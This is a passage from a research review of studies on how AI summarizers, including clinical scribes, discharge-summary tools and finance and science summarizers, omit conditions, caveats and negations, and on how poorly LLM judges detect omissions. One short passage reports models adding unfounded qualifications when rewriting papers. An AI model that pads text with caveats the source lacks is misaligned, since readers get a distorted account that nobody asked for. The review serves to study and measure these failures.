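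These two percentages have different denominators. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts averaged about 110 sentences and notes 29. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, so omissions were about nine times as common, although the percentages make them look only a little over twice as common.

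The 3.45% figure also understates the loss of relevant information, because the denominator includes greetings, small talk and everything else that doesn't belong in a note. If only half of what people said was worth recording, the notes omitted about 7% of that half.

The 450 notes come from 18 experiments with different instructions. In one, clinicians wrote the notes, and another started from a deliberately bad note, so the averages don't describe any particular system. The differences between experiments are more informative. These three used 25 notes each. A "major" error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

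| Instructions to GPT-4 | Major omissions | Minor omissions | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the facts, then write the note | 47 | 188 | 25 |
| Fill in a template, with brief advice on style | 24 | 114 | 4 |
| Fill in a template, with detailed rules | 10 | 74 | 1 |

The detailed rules required the model to include every important negative finding, state whether the patient had any drug allergies, and keep quantities, all details that a summary is likely to lose. In another series of experiments, where the model had to fill in a structured form, similar rules and other changes to the prompt together reduced major omissions from 61 to none.

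Listing the facts before writing the notes made them worse. Kirstein and colleagues found the opposite for meeting summaries, but their method also scored each fact's importance before writing the summary. Listing facts without scoring them may just add a step where details can be lost.

Asgari and colleagues chose their prompts by repeatedly testing them on a small set of consultations, so the improvement could be smaller on new consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the baseline prompts. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current models omit things, but the effect of the instructions is probably still relevant.

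### Physicians' ratings and audits of scribes

The University of California, Davis tested an ambient scribe with real patients in the summer of 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. The physicians found an omission in 18% of the rated drafts, a hallucination in 11.5%, and something from the conversation that was misplaced or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

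Some of the errors were missing conditions, which summaries of contracts also leave out. One patient was supposed to continue a medicine only under certain circumstances, but the draft said "take for one month". Another needed a blood test one week before the follow-up visit, but the draft said to have it in one week.

The 18% is probably too low. The physicians had no transcript to check against and typically rated the drafts about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report omitted details they had forgotten. The form also asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so a physician who usually writes short notes would report fewer omissions.

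Other researchers have audited scribes against scripts or lists of facts, and omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors they found. These percentages are not omission rates. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read 11 scripts, based on real appointments, to two commercial scribes. Each scribe produced 22 notes.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
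|---|---|---|
| Errors | 66 | 61 |
| Omissions | 55 | 33 |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 83% | 54% |
| Omissions per note | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Scribe B had a lower share partly because it omitted less and partly because it included more irrelevant or misplaced text.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of key facts that AI scribes omitted. The researchers played recordings of 14 simulated appointments to five scribes and checked the notes against experts' lists of key facts. Four commercial scribes omitted 13% to 19% of the facts on average. A free one omitted 34%, and its notes were much shorter, at about 270 words compared with 450 to 520. Omissions made up 76% of all errors.

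The 86% that Fox and colleagues quote comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024). The study ran transcripts through ChatGPT-4 instead of using a commercial scribe, so the figure describes an early general-purpose model that nobody had adapted for writing clinical notes.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that six AI scribes available to family doctors in Canada all wrote good to excellent notes but kept omitting details.

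Some omissions start in the transcript, before the language model writes the note. Anderson and colleagues compared four of the scribes' transcripts with professional ones and found between 6 and 22 significant errors per appointment, about a fifth of which affected the note. If the transcription software doesn't recognize the name of a drug, the model has to leave it out or guess.

An AI scribe that uses only audio also misses what people show or point to. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that received both video and audio of pharmacists asking people about their medicines, so the packets were visible. It made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, and 10 of the errors were omissions. Fox and colleagues, who cite the study, note that audio alone led to far more omissions.

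### Summaries of an existing chart

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 2023 version of GPT-4 on the notes of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of the summaries it produced, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 42% contained a hallucination. Only a third had no errors. The model most often left out findings from the physical examination, followed by the results of scans. One summary didn't mention a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

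The hallucination rate partly reflects the study's design. The hospital had removed some words from the notes to protect privacy, and 15 of the hallucinations came from GPT-4 filling in the missing words. Notes in ordinary use would not have these gaps.

Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older model, on the same visits.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
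| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |

The newer model made far fewer false statements but omitted information almost as often. Its summaries were about a third shorter (235 words compared with 370), which may have offset some of its improvement. If so, a better model won't necessarily omit less, because its summaries may become shorter rather than more complete.

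Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in a test of a chart summary tool that the software company Epic built into its hospital record system. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego on 147 summaries. The comments included 46 about missing information and five about hallucinations or other errors.

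The 46 comments don't give an omission rate, because the physicians wrote whatever they wanted and didn't check each summary systematically. The comments cover at most 46 different summaries, which is 31% of the summaries with comments and 22% of all 208 in the test. The physicians may also have overlooked some omissions because they didn't know the missing information was in the chart.

The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, and 27 of the comments concerned limits of this kind. One physician complained that the summary covered only two notes. Current models can process much more text, so this cause of omissions should have largely disappeared. But the model also left out information it had received. One summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had summarized.

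Kahl and colleagues also suspect that using a single prompt for everyone caused some omissions. An emergency physician and a family doctor need different information from the same chart.

Stanford researchers tested a newer system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 24-bed hospital unit. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians there received draft discharge summaries by email every morning. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives the results, which the team published in May 2026. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

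The 100 summaries weren't a random sample. The physicians had used 88 of them in the patient's final record, compared with 57% of summaries overall. If they tended to ignore the worst ones, the true omission rate was higher than 25%. They judged 88 of the 100 harmless even without editing, and 11 of the other 12 capable of mild harm at most.

One summary correctly said that a patient had switched from antibiotics through a drip to tablets, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading the summary could easily assume that the tablets continued the same treatment. The patient's physician thought the omission was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk.

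### Do clinicians leave out less?

According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than 15 years of research have shown that discharge reports written by clinicians are often incomplete, late or missing a workable plan for the patient's care at home. An AI summary with two omissions might therefore be better than the report the patient's family doctor would otherwise receive.

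The best evidence on this comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco. For each of 100 hospital stays, 22 physicians compared a doctor's discharge summary with one by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which. They checked both for errors against all the notes from the stay, so the doctor's version was not assumed to be correct.

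| Average per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The model omitted about twice as much as the physicians, and omissions account for four-fifths of the difference in errors. The small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true, since a doctor who had treated the patient could know things nobody had written down.

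Even so, the reviewers gave the two versions almost the same scores for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5), rating the model's summaries as less comprehensive but more concise. A hospital that relied on such scores would conclude that the model was as good as its doctors and wouldn't notice that it omitted twice as much.

The study covered stays of three to six days and excluded charts too long for the model. The result may not hold for patients with long and complicated stays, whose charts contain the most information that a summary could omit.

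In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch university hospital evaluated 292 pairs of summaries in 2025. They found the model's summaries less complete than the physicians', more concise, and about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

At least one study found the opposite. Subramanian and Rosner discuss a study by Small and colleagues in which ten junior doctors edited AI-written and human-written accounts of 100 hospital stays. Senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete, but found more invented content in them. These ratings reflect both the draft and the editing. The editors had ten minutes to look through the chart of a patient they didn't know and three minutes to make changes, so they may have had little chance to fill gaps in either version.

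The evidence is more limited for notes of conversations. Asgari and colleagues say that their best prompts produced fewer errors than clinicians make. Their human baseline, an average of one error and four omissions per note, comes from a different study with different reviewers. When they had clinicians write notes for one of their own experiments, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less. That comparison is more reliable because the same team judged both, and it doesn't support the claim for omissions.

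Fox and colleagues tested the three scribes without clinician-written notes for comparison, so their results can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than a doctor would have. They cite a larger comparison of 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

### How serious are the omissions?

A hallucination is often more dangerous than an omission. Asgari and colleagues classified 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions as major. In the ratings that Taylor and colleagues collected, 22% of drafts with a hallucination received one of the two highest scores for potential harm, compared with 11% of drafts with an omission.

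Hallucinations are worse individually, but omissions are so much more common that they can account for more of the serious errors. Asgari and colleagues counted 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. In Taylor and colleagues' study, seven drafts contained a serious omission and nine a serious hallucination. A hospital that worked only on hallucinations would leave many of the dangerous errors in place.

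Other studies don't find that omissions are milder. Williams and colleagues scored potential harm from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67 while hallucinations averaged 0.42, perhaps because many of the hallucinations were harmless guesses at removed words. But the worst error was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a gap in the notes with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. In the UCSF discharge study, five of the model's six errors that could have caused permanent harm were omissions, as were all five of the physicians' errors of that severity.

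Anderson and colleagues found 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death, nine of which involved an omission. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The one error that could have been fatal concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor had ordered immediate admission to hospital and a specific dose of an antibiotic. The note weakened these orders, as a lease summary does when it changes "shall" to "should". It said that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection, and it left out the drug's name and dose.

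All of these scores measure what could happen if nobody corrected the note, and none of the studies followed patients to see whether anyone was harmed. The scores also depend on the reader's situation. An omitted drug allergy may do no harm for years and then matter a great deal when another doctor prescribes that drug.

### Why the rates differ so widely

The studies tested different systems on different patients, but they also measured omissions in different ways.

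| Study | How reviewers looked for omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | AI models searched the transcript and rejected doubtful cases | 15.4% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians remembered their own appointments | 18% of notes |
| Stanford | Physicians judged drafts about their own patients | 25% of rated summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | Two doctors compared the summary with the original note | 47% of summaries |
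| UCSF discharge study | Two doctors compared the summary with all notes from the stay | 1.75 per summary |
| Biro and colleagues | Junior doctors checked notes of scripts they had read aloud | 2.0 per note |
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors went through the transcript by sentence | 3.8 per note |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reviewers used a list of key facts | 13% to 34% of facts |

Even among the studies that report a share of notes or summaries, the result varies threefold.

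Much of this variation probably comes from what reviewers checked the notes against. Physicians who rely on memory can report only the omissions they remember, while reviewers with a transcript or a list can check the note for each item. The rates in the table are mostly higher where reviewers compared the note with a text.

Fox and colleagues are the exception, since their reviewers had the full transcript but reported the lowest rate. Their omission count depended heavily on the rule for accepting one. The reviewing models accepted 6.1% of the 1,284 suspected cases from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected inventions. A model can check a suspected invention against the transcript, but it has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and these models had instructions to reject suspected errors whenever they could justify it. If they had accepted omissions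 at the same rate as inventions, this search would have yielded about 315 omissions instead of 78, and omissions would have been the most common kind of error.

To find out why reviewers rejected so many omissions, the team had a model examine 40 of the rejected cases. It attributed 26 to the missing fact being unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another ten to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Counting a fact as included wherever it appears can make a large difference. If a patient's allergy appears in the account of her symptoms but the allergy section is empty, these reviewers would count it as included. A doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss it, and some published methods count such a case as an omission.

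The way reviewers search also affects the mix of errors they find. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, far below the 54% to 86% in the other audits. Stricter reviewing can't fully explain the gap, because only 31% of a sample of the suspected errors were omissions. Even if the team had accepted every error in that sample, the share would have been much lower than in the other audits. In most of its searches, the team looked for particular kinds of false or misplaced statements. A reviewer who works through a list of expected facts, as Anderson and colleagues did, will mainly find missing facts.

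The 15.4% and 18% in the table's first two rows are close, but they are weak evidence that about one note in six has an omission, because both methods probably undercount. Fox and colleagues' reviewers saw everything the notes left out but rejected most of it as omissions. The physicians at Davis counted whatever they noticed, but they relied on memory alone.

Fox and colleagues report that NHS England requires any organization adopting an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no standard for calculating it, so a supplier can choose the method that gives the lowest figure.

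## Why do summarizers drop conditions, exceptions and negations?

Summaries of requests, contracts and clinical notes tend to lose the same kinds of detail, mainly because models select content by how central it looks, and a condition or exception often looks minor. Experiments support this explanation and show that the prompt affects which details the summary keeps. There is less direct evidence that models omit details because an exception is far from its rule, or because they follow patterns learned from typical documents.

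### Salience and consequences

Suppose a summarizer has 24 words to cover five facts from an invented lease. Each fact has a salience score out of 10, and the last column lists what the tenant could lose if the summary omits it.

| Fact | Words | Salience | Cost if lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat is at 12 Mill Road | 7 | 8 | £0 |
| Rent is £900 a month | 5 | 10 | £50 |
| The lease runs for twelve months | 6 | 9 | £300 |
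| The tenant may sublet to family | 6 | 6 | £400 |
| with the landlord's written consent | 5 | 2 | £1,800 |

The five facts take 29 words, so the summarizer has to drop one. Dropping the consent requirement loses only 2 of the 35 points of salience and leaves exactly 24 words, but it exposes the tenant to the largest loss. Dropping the address would not harm her, since she lives there.

A language model doesn't calculate scores like these, but it behaves similarly when space is short. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) tested what 13 models dropped first when summarizing documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. For abstracts of clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually covered the focus of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared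 mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, although a doctor needs both to judge how far to trust the finding.

The models included much the same information each time they summarized a document, so running a summarizer again is unlikely to recover what it left out. Their selections only weakly matched 18 experts' ratings of importance.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) also suggests that models and experts select different information. Four models answered questions about research on microbes and cancer. Each left out 64 to 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, but added 51 to 62 that the experts had left out and the papers supported. Only 0 to 7 additions per model were wrong. GPT-5 omitted 67 pieces and the smaller GPT-5 Nano omitted 66, so the larger model was no more likely to include what the experts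 did.

A tighter length limit makes the problem worse. In *Preserving What Matters*, completeness scores for two of three models fell from about 8 to 4 out of 10 when the models had to cover two documents in 100 words instead of summarizing each one separately. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the scoring compared the 100-word summaries with a reference of 450 to 600 words.

### Caveats in company reports

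*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models drop qualifications more readily than other content. The study used 300 management discussions from large American companies' quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss results with investors. Models reduced each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

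The team split the filings into single facts and labelled each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Context facts were the caveats, comparisons and expectations that a reader needs to interpret a headline. They made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The ratio of context facts to other facts therefore fell from about 1:3 to 1:10, so context facts were about 30% as likely as other facts to be kept.

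Two other models then judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad, based on either the full document or its summary. On average, the judgment changed for 31.5% of filings when the model read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 7.0% when it read the original again. To test whether missing context caused these changes, Lee and colleagues added omitted facts back to the summaries that had changed the judgment. Adding context restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

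The difference was smaller for the calls, whose summaries kept most of the context. Models made all the judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how often human investors would change their minds.

Extra space only partly solved the problem. In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues raised the limit from 5 bullet points to 40, and judgments still changed much more often than they did on rereading. Changing the instruction helped more. With a prompt to include the comparison, caveat or qualifier needed to interpret each point, the share of judgments about filings that changed fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, at almost the same summary length. The original summaries therefore had room for more of the important caveats, but the model had filled it with other content.

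Researchers care whether such omissions are random or systematic. Random omissions may largely cancel out over thousands of filings, though not for a tenant with only one lease. If models regularly drop caveats, the average will be wrong too. LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes a paper that examines the problem as one of measurement error, *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (revised in July 2026). Grieser, Cookson and colleagues had four models summarize the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024, and studied the effects of both omissions and "injections", or added content.

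### Lost qualifiers in scientific summaries

The main study of lost qualifiers concerns scientific papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 100 full-length medical articles and 200 abstracts, of which half came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

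Two experts looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: applying a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 shortened this to "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison.

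Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. Each figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus those 20.

| Model | Tested from | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2024 | −1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 14 | 26 |
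| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2024 | 31 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 20 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 2025 | 21 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2025 | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 2025 | 69 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main analysis, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3 times). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. The instruction also didn't mention qualifiers, which Lee and colleagues asked for directly in the prompt that worked.

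Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models generalized more. This is mostly true within each company's models, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than its two predecessors. The comparison across all ten models is less conclusive, because four of the six newer ones had lower figures than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also used most of the newer models through chat websites with undisclosed settings, and the older ones in the table through a programming interface. Minimizing the randomness setting alone lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The two LLaMA models had the same settings, so the rise from 31 to 69 between them is the clearest evidence that newer models did worse.

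Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full-length articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those written by experts for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', so shortening a text doesn't have to remove the limits on its conclusions. The comparison didn't include any Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

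The loss of scope is the finding that matters for binding documents. The words "through 26 weeks" limit a medical result just as "for up to three months" limits a right to sublet. A change of tense matters less in a lease, which is already written in the present tense. The figures in the table are not rates of lost conditions, because the experts counted a change of tense as a broader conclusion even if the summary kept every qualifier. For example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery.

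No one seems to have published a repeat of this study with 2026 models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) found a different problem, that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others added unfounded qualifications when rewriting research papers. The same models could still omit real conditions from a short summary, which, unlike a rewrite, has to leave out most of the text.

Evidence on hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" is mixed. *SciZoom* (2026) found that they became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, which might reflect AI-assisted writing or a change in authors' habits. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing Japanese YouTube videos reduced the rate of hedges overall but increased the rate of formal ones. Summarizers could therefore be more likely to keep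 a formal "may" in a contract than a speaker's "I think".

### Training and preferences

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human feedback, in which a model learns to write answers that people rate highly, contributes to the problem. If raters prefer short, confident answers, the model will learn to leave out caveats. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones, but people may prefer a summary without noticing or approving of what it left out.

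Other experiments show that the goals developers set can cause omissions. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), a LLaMA model scored 0.73 for completeness when steered towards completeness and 0.57 when steered towards conciseness. When steered towards both, it scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.69 for conciseness, so it could be fairly brief without leaving out much more. Training on experts' summaries of court decisions also made a small model cover less, as described earlier. These experiments don't establish how many of commercial assistants' omissions come from their training.

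Ratings can also reward caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, AI reviewers scored 144 rewritten passages before and after unfounded qualifications were removed. The shorter versions scored 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale. A model trained on such scores might learn to add caveats whether or not the source contained them.

### Position and distance

Models often make better use of the beginning and end of a long text than of the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes experiments in which the order of the material changed the summary. In one, Olabisi and Agrawal grouped tweets by dialect, and the summaries could favour whichever group came first.

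In other tests, the effect of position was small. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how closely summaries resembled each part of the source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The effect was also small in the court decisions that Elaraby and Litman studied.

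*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that all the models it tested neglected evidence in the middle of documents before further training. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce this bias, though the models then selected lower-quality evidence. In most of the collections, the human-written summaries drew evenly on the whole document, but in LexAbSumm, a legal collection, they relied more on the end.

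The beginning isn't always the safest place, since the agents' summaries that Wang and colleagues tested lost the earliest constraints most often.

Distance between related passages is a separate problem. A model could read every page equally well and still fail to connect a subletting rule on page nine with a definition on page one. The sentence "'family member' means a spouse or child" looks unimportant on its own because it doesn't mention subletting. Moving an exception closer to or further from its rule in otherwise identical contracts would test the effect of distance, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

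Lee and colleagues provide a weak indirect test. In one condition, they split each document into pieces and had the model summarize each piece separately, which kept distant caveats apart from their headlines. The share of changed judgments rose from 24.9% to 29.8% for the calls but fell slightly from 31.5% to 30.1% for the filings.

### Expectations and negation

A model might also describe what documents of a certain type usually say, rather than what the document it is summarizing says. If most leases allow subletting with consent, a summary might miss that a particular lease forbids it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. Asked how researchers had tested a microphone, an AI system correctly listed four types of measurement but left out the calibration settings, equipment and test conditions specific to that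 study. The system might equally have omitted these details because they looked minor.

Trienes and colleagues found some evidence against a simple version of this theory, in which summarizers always drop unusual content. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed side effects, but when an abstract did, the summaries covered them fairly consistently.

Expectations may matter more for negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not" (here, "Madrid"). A correct answer requires the model to suppress the usual answer and promote another, such as "Paris". The team reduced the failures by training models to shift their preferences further when they had been more confident of the original answer.

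A summarizer has an easier task because it can copy the "not" from the text. There seems to be no published controlled test of how often summaries lose a negation, which would require pairs of documents that differ only in that word. The programming sessions described earlier suggest that whole prohibitions aren't especially likely to be dropped, since summaries omitted instructions about what to leave alone roughly as often as instructions on how to work.

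### What the prompt asks for

A prompt that asks only for progress and next steps can lead the model to leave out limits. Prompt wording is among the best-supported causes of omissions because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. Summaries of company filings kept more caveats when the prompt asked for them, and summaries for AI agents kept more constraints when there was a heading for them.

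*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested whether summaries that models wrote with one question in mind were useful for answering others. The summaries were good for answering the original question. On questions the models hadn't seen, summaries by Qwen3.8-flash were 2.9 percentage points less useful than the passages with random sentences deleted, and those by GPT-6.1-sol were not clearly better than random deletion. A tenant has the same problem if she asks for a summary of what she has to pay and later uses it to decide whether her sister can move in.

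Repeated summarizing compounds all these losses. If each summary keeps 90% of the conditions in the previous one, 59% remain after five rounds (0.9⁵). Lee and colleagues cite work by Mohamed and colleagues (2025) showing that distortions can accumulate when language models repeatedly rewrite information. AI agents' summaries also lost more rules over successive compactions.

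## Can an automatic checker or a human reader notice what is missing?

Automatic checkers usually catch added or changed statements in a summary, but most do little better than chance at detecting omissions. They improve when they list the facts in the source and then check the summary for each one, but they still miss more than half of the omissions. In two small studies, doctors missed between half and three-quarters of omissions.

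Unlike a false sentence, a missing clause gives a reviewer nothing in the summary to compare with the lease. To find it, she has to read the whole lease and check whether the summary conveys each term.

### Finding deleted lines

Language models have trouble identifying missing text even when they are given the original alongside the shortened copy. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and was asked which lines were missing, a task that a short program could do perfectly.

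The researchers scored the models with F1, which falls if a model misses a deleted line or names one that is still there. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100 when it could reason before answering. No model scored above 40 on the code.

Three of the models also had to find lines from *Harry Potter* that had been inserted into the poems and code. They scored about 99 on the poems, compared with 30 to 74 when lines were missing, and at least 86 on the code, compared with 29 to 36. The inserted lines may have been easier to find partly because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in an old poem, even to someone who has never seen the original poem.

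Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that transformers (the design behind most language models) use to relate pieces of text. Each piece has a "key", and the model draws on the pieces whose keys best match its current query. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so attention has nothing to select there.

The researchers tested this by putting a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted text. Average scores rose from 67 to 83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where the deletions are, which would help a human reader too.

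The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone trying to catch a single lost condition. They all date from early 2025 or before, and there seem to be no published scores for current models, which can often write and run a program to compare the two texts. Such a program would find every deleted line but would be little use on a summary that rewords the source.

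### Can AI judges find a missing fact?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to check another model's output. Developers use such judges to test AI scribes because doctors can't review every note. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test whether judges notice omissions. In each pair, one note contained every fact on an audited list from the consultation, and the other was a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The main results cover 495 pairs.

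The team tested eight versions of a judge, which combined three choices:

- whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note, or also if anything important was missing
- whether the judge answered yes or no, or gave a score out of 10
- whether it judged each note once or eight times

Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, which is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note lower, plus half the share of ties. One version of the judge gave a single score for both support and completeness. It scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs, the same as the other note in 63%, and higher in the remaining 10%. Its paired discrimination was therefore about 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2).

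The eight versions of the judge, which all used the same OpenAI model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Guessing would give 0.5. When the team repeated two of the versions with a Gemini model, the scores were 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

Paired discrimination overstates how useful a judge would be, because nobody checking a real note has a complete version to compare it with. The judge has to assess each note on its own, so its usefulness depends on its detection rate (the share of notes with an omission that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of complete notes that it flags). The version of the judge with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version flagged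 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

The choice of model affects how well a judge detects omissions. One Gemini judge detected about 20% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. No version using the OpenAI model matched this.

### Remedies that failed

Three changes each raised the judge's paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average: asking it about completeness, having it give a score instead of a yes or no, and running it eight times. Even with all three, the judge was barely more likely to flag a note with an omission than a complete one.

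Changing the prompt's wording had mixed results. Composo, where Fox works, uses a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line alone didn't help; detection was 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes, and its paired discrimination was only 0.556.

The team also tried an optimizer, software that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Testing on the first 20 alone would have wrongly suggested that the new prompt was better.

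Fox and colleagues think these remedies failed because a judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. This would also explain why the contract debate described earlier recovered so few lost conditions.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The approach that worked turns one question about absence into many questions about presence. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in five steps:

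1. A language model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and labels it present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline takes a second look at every fact labelled absent, and requires a quotation as evidence if the fact turns out to be in the note.
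5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

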